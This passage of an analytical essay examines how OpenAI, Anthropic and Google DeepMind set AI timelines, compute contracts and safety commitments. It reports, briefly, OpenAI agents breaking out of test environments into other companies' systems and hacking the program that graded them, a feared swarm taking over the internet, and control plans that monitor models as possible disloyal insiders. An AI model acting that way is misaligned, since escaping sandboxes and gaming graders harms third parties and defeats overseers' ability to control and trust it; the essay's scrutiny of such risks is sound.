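The promise should also have become easier to keep, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and none of what it bought later. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, the promised amount would be less than 7% of the total after one year and just over 2% after two. A lack of chips is therefore a weak excuse. A change of mind about the research would be a better one. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that safety work should focus on rigorous testing of models under development, with less emphasis on theories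 for future ones. But the team's trouble getting chips began well before they wrote that. The sources disagreed only about whether it began at the start or got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023.

OpenAI's later goals do not fit the four-year deadline. Leike's schedule required an automated alignment researcher by about July 2026. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says this system could also do alignment research. If the two are roughly the same kind of system, the schedule has slipped by about 20 months. To meet the original deadline, OpenAI would have to solve superintelligence alignment by mid-2027, eight months before it plans to have the tool that was supposed to help. In practice the target has moved, whether or not OpenAI has formally changed the original date.

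### An intern by September 2026

OpenAI announced its current goals in a livestream in October 2025. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, the company aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman admitted that "we may totally fail at this goal", but thought it was in the public interest to announce it. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him as calling both dates "plausible" and the two goals the "core thrust of our research program". The dates therefore mattered at least to how OpenAI organized its research.

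On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the first goal by its own measurements. It defined a research intern as an AI that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI supported this mostly with figures on how much its researchers use coding agents. The median researcher used them only modestly in January, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth a day at OpenAI's customer prices, or about $150,000 per 250-day working year. The top tenth of researchers by usage each used more than $7,000 worth a day. By then, agents were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked.

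These figures measure use, which can be high even when it produces little progress. An agent that runs for eight hours and fails still counts as a workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI also published figures that measure results more directly. Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, and the number of experiments per researcher increased. But OpenAI used an AI to judge whether agents succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Researchers may have run more experiments partly because they now have more computing power.

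OpenAI acknowledged that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expected its overall research to speed up less than these measures suggest, because the work hardest to automate would take up more of researchers' time.

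Whether OpenAI met the goal depends on the definition. In October 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the near-term aim was to prove the intern could handle whole packages of work and reliably propose follow-up experiments. The September 2026 definition requires neither, and it doesn't state how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. OpenAI's claim is quite plausible under the later definition, but the small share of planning in the agents' output is a reason to doubt that they met the earlier one, and the published figures don't settle the question.

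Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for setting the goal, defining it, taking the measurements and awarding the grade itself. This doesn't mean that OpenAI changed the definition to pass, since Pachocki was speaking in a livestream and reporters were summarizing him. But OpenAI could have prevented the dispute by publishing a test in October 2025 and asking someone else to run it.

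### What meeting one target shows about the next

Meeting a target should make people more confident in the next one, but less so if the target was easy to meet. Suppose there is a 50% chance that OpenAI is good at forecasting its own research, and that a good forecaster would pass a strict test of the intern 80% of the time and an overconfident one 40% of the time. Passing should then raise the 50% to 67%. If OpenAI can choose the definition afterward, a good forecaster might announce success 95% of the time and an overconfident one 80% of the time. The announcement should then raise the 50% only to 54%.

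People inside the company may update more than this, because they set a date that outsiders doubted, worked toward it for a year and announced that they had met it on time. Anyone who now argues that March 2028 is unrealistic will have to explain why the last doubters were wrong. The leaders who set both dates also have reputations to protect, and earlier research found this to be one of the stronger reasons people stick with a plan.

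The second goal also requires different abilities. An intern carries out tasks that somebody else has defined, but The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* describes the 2028 system as one that can run independent research projects. It would have to choose what to study and notice when a project isn't worth finishing. OpenAI's agents did these parts of research least in 2026, so success with the intern is only weak evidence that the later system could do them.

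The date could equally be too late. In September 2026 OpenAI was still aiming for March 2028, the date it had chosen 11 months earlier, and said it was making "strong progress". Most forecasters who follow AI closely, however, had moved their dates earlier since January. In November the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, a higher bar than OpenAI's goal, would arrive in 2027. If OpenAI's safety teams plan to have their methods ready by March 2028, an AI researcher that arrives a year early would be a bigger problem than one that arrives a year late.

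An unchanged date could mean that OpenAI reviewed it carefully, grew attached to its original choice or never reconsidered it. OpenAI could help outsiders tell which by publishing and updating a probability of meeting the March 2028 goal, and by specifying now which tasks the automated researcher must complete, how often and with how much help. It has already promised to keep publishing its progress toward self-improving AI, so it would only need to add a forecast to those reports.

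Dated goals have an advantage over vague ones because a company that sets them can be proved wrong. If OpenAI had said only that it hoped to automate research eventually, nobody could have criticized its definition of an intern. Similarly, because OpenAI had promised Superalignment 20% of its computing power rather than "substantial resources," Kahn could show that the company had not delivered it.

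### Computing contracts as bets on a date

OpenAI can redefine a research goal on its own, but it needs the supplier's agreement to change a contract for computing power, because the supplier has relied on that contract to buy land, chips and electricity, often with borrowed money.

Computing capacity takes years to build, so a company has to order it long before it knows how much it will need. For example, the finance website inter.capital describes an April 2026 agreement under which Broadcom will supply Google's chips to Anthropic from 2027 through 2031. A company placing such an order has to estimate how good its models will be during the contract, how much customers will pay for them and how much of that business competitors will take. The first estimate depends on the company's AI timeline. A company can therefore be right about when AGI will arrive and still order far too much, if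 customers are slow to adopt it or a competitor sells it for less.

Research on sunk costs suggests that people are slower to cancel a plan once they have spent money on it. With computing contracts, the bigger obstacle is usually the money the company still owes, so the timeline assumptions behind these contracts are the hardest to withdraw.

OpenAI has changed its spending plans several times. In October 2025, Altman described about 30 gigawatts of capacity costing about $1.4 trillion, and The Decoder reported him saying that the company would eventually need hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to sustain it. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, the company gave investors a figure of $600 billion in February 2026 and $856 billion in a private presentation in July. Also in July, Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly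 rise from US$600B to US$750B*, wrote that the figure would reportedly rise to $750 billion. The last row below comes from a tally of signed contracts in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026).

| Date | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | Total cost of about 30 gigawatts |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Computing power to 2030 |
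| July 2026 (Hess) | $750 billion | Computing power to 2030 |
| July 2026 (Stan) | About $856 billion | Computing power and infrastructure, 2026–2030 |
| November 2026 | $730 billion | Signed contracts, counting optional amounts at their maximum |

The amounts measure different things, so the drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion is not a cut of more than half. Part of the later increase may also come from counting infrastructure. Still, OpenAI presented the February figure as a moderation of its plans, and five months later it was planning to spend considerably more. Forecast timelines to AGI had lengthened by February and shortened by July, so these changes fit a company that was following the evidence, but they also fit one that was following its investors' mood.

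OpenAI's financial backers have been more cautious, scaling back their promises in 2026, the same year OpenAI revised its spending upward. The chipmaker Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI but instead bought a $30 billion stake in early 2026, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). In August, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reported that Nvidia was reducing a proposed guarantee for an Ohio site from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion. In October, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI had lowered the target for its latest funding round by $10 billion.

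In his April 2026 principles, Altman defended the spending on grounds that do not depend on any date. He wrote that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" comes from a belief in universal prosperity. He could hold that belief through ten years of disappointing revenue, but OpenAI would still have to pay its suppliers on schedule.

### What a one-year delay would cost

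Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an interview in early 2026 that a small error in timing could ruin a company that buys computing power to match its revenue forecast, even if the company is right about where AI is heading.

OpenAI's projections show how this could happen. In the July presentation that Stan describes, the company expected revenue of about $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. It also expected to spend $278 billion more than it took in over those five years. To reach the 2030 figure at a constant rate, revenue would have to grow by about 77% a year. If that growth started a year late, 2030 revenue would be about $198 billion.

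| Year | Revenue as planned | Revenue one year late |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $36 billion | $36 billion |
| 2027 | $64 billion | $36 billion |
| 2028 | $112 billion | $64 billion |
| 2029 | $198 billion | $112 billion |
| 2030 | $350 billion | $198 billion |
| Total | $760 billion | $446 billion |

The delay reduces OpenAI's total revenue by $314 billion. This number doesn't depend on the assumption of constant growth, because the late version always repeats the first year's $36 billion and loses the last year's $350 billion. If OpenAI's costs stayed the same, its shortfall would rise from $278 billion to $592 billion. Costs would probably fall a little, since serving fewer customers takes less computing power. If OpenAI saved 30 cents for every dollar of lost revenue, the shortfall would be about $498 billion.

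To cover even that smaller increase, OpenAI would need 11 more funding rounds of the size it was seeking in October, and would have to seek them just after missing its forecast. In this example, OpenAI is wrong about AI only on the date and would earn its $350 billion in 2031, but it could run out of money before then.

At the constant growth rate in the table, OpenAI's revenue would not reach $100 billion until 2028. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’* (2025), Altman hinted that it might do so by 2027, so an error of a year is quite possible.

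Ordering too little is also risky. If demand arrives a year early, a company without enough capacity has to turn customers away, and its researchers have to compete with the remaining customers for chips. This may be why Anthropic kept buying despite Amodei's warning. AIStockWire counts $671.5 billion in signed contracts for Anthropic, including $245 billion signed or amended after June 2026. By then, AI revenue had grown much faster than forecasters expected, so the purchases may be a sensible response to evidence. But if growth slows, Anthropic will have a much bigger commitment to reverse than when Amodei gave the warning.

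### How much could be undone

Computing contracts bind buyers less firmly than their size suggests, and some are easy to leave. According to inter.capital, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power through May 2029, or up to $45 billion in all, but either company can leave with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic's forecast changed and it gave notice, it would owe about three more payments, or $3.75 billion. The same term also puts Anthropic at risk, because SpaceX could leave when Anthropic needs the capacity most.

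Other contracts are much stricter. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's total as non-cancelable. This includes minimum payments that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the computing power. Anthropic can leave those three deals if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, but a change in Anthropic's AI timeline would not be grounds for leaving. Another $218 billion is partly cancelable.

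OpenAI has no public filing of its own, so less is known about it. Company announcements and suppliers' filings do not disclose whether it can cancel $688 billion of its contracts, about 94% of the total. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of OpenAI's forecast is locked in. OpenAI presumably knows, and it could publish how much it would still owe if it decided next year to stop growing.

A buyer can also renegotiate. OpenAI accounts for all of Oracle's roughly $300 billion on the AIStockWire tally, so Oracle would probably accept slower payments rather than force its only large AI customer into bankruptcy. Nvidia has already reduced its investment and guarantee, so companies in this industry do revise very large agreements, although a letter of intent and a proposed guarantee are much easier to revise than a signed contract.

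A buyer can also resell capacity it doesn't need, as data center tenants often do. This works well if only that buyer overestimated its needs. If OpenAI loses customers to Anthropic, Anthropic will need more chips and may want OpenAI's. But if the whole industry has expected powerful AI too soon, everyone will be trying to sell at once. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the contracts on AIStockWire's list, so each would be the other's most obvious buyer. Resale therefore protects a company much better against a wrong forecast of its market share than against a wrong AI timeline.

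The contracts can also make it harder to slow down for safety. In July 2026, after its agents had broken out of their test environments and into other companies' systems, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted its Astra model further because of evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the training work that OpenAI analyzed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved about 85% of the freed computing power to other models. OpenAI concluded that restricted computing power will naturally move to other uses. This helps the company use chips it has to keep paying for, but it also means that restricting one model may do little to slow the company as a whole.

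In 2023 Leike told Filan that he would "really love to avoid" a situation in which a company has a model that is probably safe, some experts are still worried, and each week of waiting costs a billion dollars. In his scenario, the pressure to release the model keeps growing as the company waits week after week. In July OpenAI projected spending $856 billion over five years on computing power and infrastructure alone, or about $3.3 billion a week.

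## Anthropic and the safety plan of 2024: commitments tied to future thresholds

Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 partly to resist the kind of pressure Leike described. The policy committed the company to pausing training if its safety measures fell behind its models, and many AI safety researchers elsewhere based their own plans on promises like this. Anthropic withdrew the commitment in February 2026. In November it disclosed that it had met the policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research.

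### Why a safety company builds frontier AI

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why the company exists. The computing power used for the largest models was growing about tenfold a year, and some of Anthropic's founders had shown that bigger models trained on more data improve predictably. AI had also overcome obstacles that looked serious in 2019, such as logical reasoning. Anthropic concluded that AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution and that its effects might start within a decade. It added that this view could be completely wrong and that working on AI might have biased its judgment.

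Anthropic then argued in the essay that safety researchers need the most advanced models, because the worst problems might appear only in AI close to human level and some safety methods work only on large models. If large models turned out to be very dangerous, proving it would probably require large models too. Anthropic accepted that this research could speed up a dangerous technology, but thought that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated systems.

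The essay's argument also assumes, mostly implicitly, that others will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does. Amodei (2026) comes closer to stating this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". This assumption supports the whole strategy, because a company that could prevent dangerous AI by staying out would have much less reason to join in.

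*Core views* also describes when Anthropic should change course. If making AI safe is practically impossible, the company's job is to prove it and help the world stop. Signs of this "may be sudden and hard to spot", so Anthropic said it should act as though this might be the case until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. It did not say how much evidence would be sufficient.

In a note on the essay, the researcher Andy Matuschak objected that it never discusses incentives. He argued that Anthropic's founders, funders and staff would all face strong pressure to speed up, and that a company that says it will resist needs to explain how. The scaling policy, published six months after the essay, partly answered this objection.

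### The dates so far

Anthropic has been unusually specific about when it expects powerful AI. After the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Amodei wrote that AI might amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030. A month later, the company told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In January 2026 Amodei was a little vaguer, writing that the critical period for building such AI was very likely within the next several years (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). In the same essay, he wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its successors on its own.

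As of early December 2026, the White House window has a few months left. In mathematics, AI that can solve a Millennium Prize problem has arguably already passed the bar. But *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation, its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that, as of November 30, Amodei thought AI could not yet build its successors without human help but could do so "in the near future".

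The window therefore looks somewhat too early for AI that matches top scientists in most fields. It may still prove more accurate than the Metaculus median, which was 2031 at the start of 2025, and nothing so far contradicts the outer limit of 2030.

Anthropic's decision to build frontier models would still hold if its timeline estimate were off by several years, since it made that decision when it thought the big effects might be a decade away. The scaling policy is more sensitive to such errors because it depends on how fast AI moves from one level of capability to the next.

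### Putting off the cost until a threshold

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. For example, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

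Anthropic defined the second and third levels in detail and left the fourth and later ones largely undefined until it knew more about what such models could do. This put off the most burdensome decisions, which is reasonable if the danger is still distant, because safeguards against a capability that no model has yet may be the wrong ones and slow the company down in the meantime.

But waiting works only if tests give enough warning. Suppose Anthropic can tell when its models are a year away from a dangerous capability at the current pace of progress, and the safeguards take nine months to build. It finishes with three months to spare. If progress doubles in speed, the dangerous model arrives after six months and the safeguards are three months late. The policy can fail this way even if every test is accurate and everyone does their job.

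The plan for the later levels also depended on governments. Anthropic expected that one company would find it difficult or impossible to achieve some safeguards alone, such as protection against misuse by governments. It hoped that by the time these safeguards were needed, the danger would be obvious and governments would help. This was a forecast about politics as well as AI, and the policy set no deadline for it to come true.

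*Core views* had already said that large models can differ from small ones in sudden and unpredictable ways, which was a reason to doubt that there would be enough warning. A company that believed this could sensibly adopt the policy as better than nothing, but it should not have counted on having much time.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Anthropic (2026) explained in a post on version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, that it had changed its approach because the thresholds were much harder to recognize than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available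 before they end.

Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and the US federal government had come to care more about competitiveness. Some of the safeguards Anthropic had in mind for later levels looked out of reach for a company acting alone. It cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. Instead, it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, which it promises to grade in public, and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

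The company also argued that a pause by one developer could make the world "less safe", because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

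These reasons do not include AI turning out to be slower or safer than Anthropic expected. Anthropic could also have made the argument about competitors in 2023, but it made the promise anyway. Since then, it had lowered its estimate of the chance that others would join in, which was reasonable after two and a half years without a federal law. But if Anthropic had said in 2023 how long it would wait for governments, outsiders could have told in advance when the promise was likely to lapse.

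Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic says in its post that it always meant the policy to be a "living document". Both can be right, but a promise that the company can amend before it becomes hard to keep is a weak constraint. The old policy did lead Anthropic to build better filters against requests for help with weapons and to turn on the third level of safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version.

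Unlike the bank's loan officers, Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. But it later removed the most burdensome consequence of crossing one, before its models reached the levels where that consequence would have hurt the company most.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November

The revised policy still has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and a company can meet it in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The other, Zinner explains, is to "observe or expect" a doubling of the baseline pace of progress. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

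In August 2026 Anthropic's risk report said that leading indicators pointed to acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, which saw an unredacted version, thought the public version understated the acceleration and calculated that the unredacted figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not.

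The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. A threshold that depends on such a measurement gives the company a lot of discretion, even if everyone involved is honest.

Anthropic's warnings to investors changed within weeks. In its October 26 filing for its sale of shares to the public, the company said that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it added that this had happened to it before. On November 9 it wrote that it did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it said it had determined that it met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The last two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's progress.

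Allowing a forecast to count improves on the 2023 approach because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research that produced it, so a company that waits for clear measurements will act late. But outsiders cannot check the forecast. In the filing, Anthropic does not say which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not discuss because of Anthropic's redactions.

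Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. Its plans for that point include ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models are aligned, and detailed records of its AI development, which AI would search for suspicious behavior by staff or other AI systems. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

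### Amodei's case for slowing down

By then Amodei had started asking for a slowdown. He gave two reasons in his September essay: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation, and OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems. He described the agents as a devoted collective whose members sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

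He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators employee-level access, that companies and governments in democracies coordinate on standards and speed, and that the United States seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone.

Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. He thought the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, and compared studying them to doing experiments on bacteria to learn human psychology. He considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He clearly explains why he changed his mind, although MIRI and others would say that the extra years would also have helped theoretical and political work.

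At the end of November, Amodei (2026) turned the proposal into an outline for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pace the frontier more generally. He still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic took some steps without waiting for Congress. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. It paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work. It will also wait 14 days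 after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models.

Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter as long as the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended for the industry. Researchers can keep using the old model during a wait, so how much it slows the company down depends on how much better the new model is. If the new model makes research *b* times as fast as the old one did, a wait of *W* days sets the company back by *W* × (1 − 1/*b*) days.

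| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old | Setback from 14 days | Setback from 60 days | Setback from 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

A waiting period is therefore a small sacrifice while models improve gradually and a much larger one if a model is a big jump, which is when a pause would be most useful. But a 14-day wait can never delay a company by more than 14 days. For now the six-week delay is the larger sacrifice, and Amodei called it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

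Critics doubted that Amodei was the right person to propose this. Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) agreed with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race he wanted to slow, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. In October, Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) concluded from the company's filing that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. The November steps show that this was too pessimistic, at least for delays of a few weeks.

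### The plan many researchers shared in 2024

Anthropic's policy mattered to many people outside the company. In April 2026, a researcher who had helped write an early proposal for such policies published a retrospective on "the plan" for AI safety as they had understood it in mid-2024.

The first step was to gain time. Companies would make conditional commitments like Anthropic's, and governments would set red lines for AI. A less attractive alternative was for a careful company to get many months ahead of its rivals and use that lead to work on safety. The second step was to build AI capable enough to do useful research but still weak enough to control. The control methods could be improvised and could fail on much stronger systems, as long as they worked on models that could double or triple researchers' productivity. The third step was to turn this work into technical and political solutions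 for superintelligence. The author thought this step got the least attention and that many people hoped to improvise it.

The plan rested on several assumptions:

- Nobody could halt AI development soon, but companies and governments might agree to pause once the danger was plain.
- People could not solve alignment in time without help from AI.
- Fairly weak AI could do a lot of useful safety research.
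- Researchers could state the problems precisely enough for AI to work on them, even if AI was only good at tasks with answers that are easy to check.

All four depend on the assumption that takeoff will include a period when AI is a strong research assistant but not yet a serious threat, and that this period will last long enough to be useful. OpenAI's Superalignment team relied on the same assumption when it planned to build an automated alignment researcher first.

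Researchers put a lot of work into the plan. They developed evaluations, which are tests for dangerous capabilities, because conditional commitments cannot work without them and because alarming results might persuade politicians. They worked on methods for aligning and controlling existing models. They also explored ideas not yet practical, such as reverse-engineering neural networks, in case AI could take over the research later. Many went to Anthropic, which offered good conditions for technical research, led on voluntary commitments and gave them a chance to influence decisions.

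### What failed and what still gives hope

By April 2026 the author no longer expected unilateral commitments to hold. Most other companies' policies had been looser than Anthropic's from the start, many never mentioned withdrawing a model, and Anthropic had now loosened its own. AI had progressed fast enough that nearly complete automation of coding by 2028 was a real possibility, which left less time for every step. The more ambitious technical research had mostly not succeeded, and the US government was openly hostile to AI safety.

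The author was also uneasy about how much the field now depended on Anthropic. In 2024 it probably employed more of the field's talent, weighted by skill, than any other organization, and by 2026 it employed a majority. That could be an advantage if the best remaining plan was for Anthropic to win. But if Anthropic was wrong about an important question, or if profit and status were distorting its judgment, few people outside the company could correct it.

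One reader thought the author exaggerated, since many safety organizations have no connection to Anthropic. Another suggested that these independent organizations exist but have little influence on technical work, because the most worrying behavior does not appear in the small models they can study. *Core views* makes the same argument. If it is correct, the best researchers have good reason to join a frontier company, and the field loses independent critics.

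The author did not think the situation was hopeless. Improvised alignment methods had worked better than expected, Anthropic seemed more likely to gain and keep a lead, and governments outside the United States might have more influence over AI than the author once thought. Nearly everyone still wants to avoid dying because of misaligned AI, and the American public distrusts AI and big technology companies.

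A reader objected that this had never been the whole field's plan. The reader associated it with Constellation, a shared workplace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, and said that Lightcone, a nonprofit that runs forums and events for the field, had spent much of its effort ensuring that others also pursued different plans. MIRI, for example, was already campaigning for a halt, which the retrospective's plan assumed was infeasible.

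Events since April have helped some parts of the plan and hurt others. METR's November estimate suggests that AI now speeds up research at Anthropic considerably, so the second step has partly happened. But the estimate concerns how fast models become more capable, and it doesn't show that alignment research is keeping up. The six-week delay is a small example of the less attractive way to gain time. Anthropic is giving up part of its lead for safety, and if its rivals are only a few months behind, it can't do this many times.

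### Whether the race assumption was open to revision

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a short statement against the company. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and accuses the company of using a reputation for safety to amass power. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. They include MIRI's Nate Soares and Resolution's Geoffrey Irving, which is more evidence that the field was never united behind Anthropic.

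In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) reports the center's charges that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

The statement also says that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges. That word is unfair as a description of the February change, which the company explained publicly at length. It better describes the November determination, which Zinner found in a securities filing and could not find announced separately.

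In an essay twelve days later, Amodei answers the main charge, whether or not he had the statement in mind. He writes that the "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and making rivals copy them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in those practices. He admits that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

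The critics argue that Anthropic adjusts everything except its decision to race. Amodei writes that the company's theory of change "remains the same today". When governments did nothing, Anthropic concluded that it should not pause alone, and when AI sped up, it concluded that the whole industry should slow down together. It did not say publicly in either case that leaving the frontier might be better. The one condition it has given for stopping is coming to believe that nobody can build AI safely, and it would make that judgment itself. *Core views* said the company should assume this might be true until it had evidence otherwise.

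The race assumption is also becoming harder to give up. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion from investors who could read that plan, and it has signed large computing contracts. The founders will probably keep control through a special class of shares, so shareholders cannot easily force them to race, but nobody else can easily make them reconsider either.

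On another reading, Anthropic has revised its policy as evidence arrived and kept the race assumption because the evidence supports it. OpenAI, Google and others have kept building stronger models, and there is little sign that they would have stopped if Anthropic had. Anthropic's leaders have explained when and why they made their changes, including some that cost the company money. In 2023 Amodei saw little use for a pause, but by the end of 2026 he had delayed Anthropic's next model. Outside pressure may have contributed. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned over the risk of extinction days before the September essay. But the acceleration was real, and a company that ignored it would look much more entrenched.

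Both readings can be correct, because they concern different beliefs. There is strong evidence that others will build powerful AI, but that doesn't imply that Anthropic reduces the risk by competing with them, for which there is far less evidence. Suppose Anthropic's example lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, but its presence brings powerful AI six months closer. If each lost month of preparation adds 0.2 points of risk, the overall risk falls by 0.8 points, but if each month adds 0.4 points, the overall risk rises by 0.4.

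Amodei's own argument implies that this balance has shifted. If researchers could do little with extra time in 2023 but each extra month is now very valuable, then Anthropic did little harm by speeding up the field in 2023 but would do much more now, and it needs a correspondingly stronger case for staying at the frontier. Anthropic has begun to slow down, which is one way to respond, but a company that took the point seriously would also publish its estimate of how much it accelerates everyone else.

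The next evidence could come in January, when Anthropic has to decide whether its safety work justifies starting the delayed training. If Anthropic said beforehand what results it needed to see, METR's embedded evaluators could report whether it had seen them. A federal law imposing a 90-day wait on every American company would be a harder test, because Anthropic could no longer say that its domestic rivals would overtake it during the wait. It would then have to accept the limit or rely entirely on the argument about authoritarian states.

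## Google DeepMind: a safety plan that lists its assumptions

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote down its main assumptions, whereas critics had to piece together Anthropic's mostly implicit assumption about the race from essays and filings. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind plans to prevent AI from seriously harming humanity and which beliefs about AI development the plan relies on.

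The plan covers AI that matches or beats 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later. Google DeepMind will first try to train models to pursue the goals it intends, using AI to help people judge the models' output. In case that fails, the company will also treat each model as a possibly disloyal insider, restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

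### Four of the five assumptions

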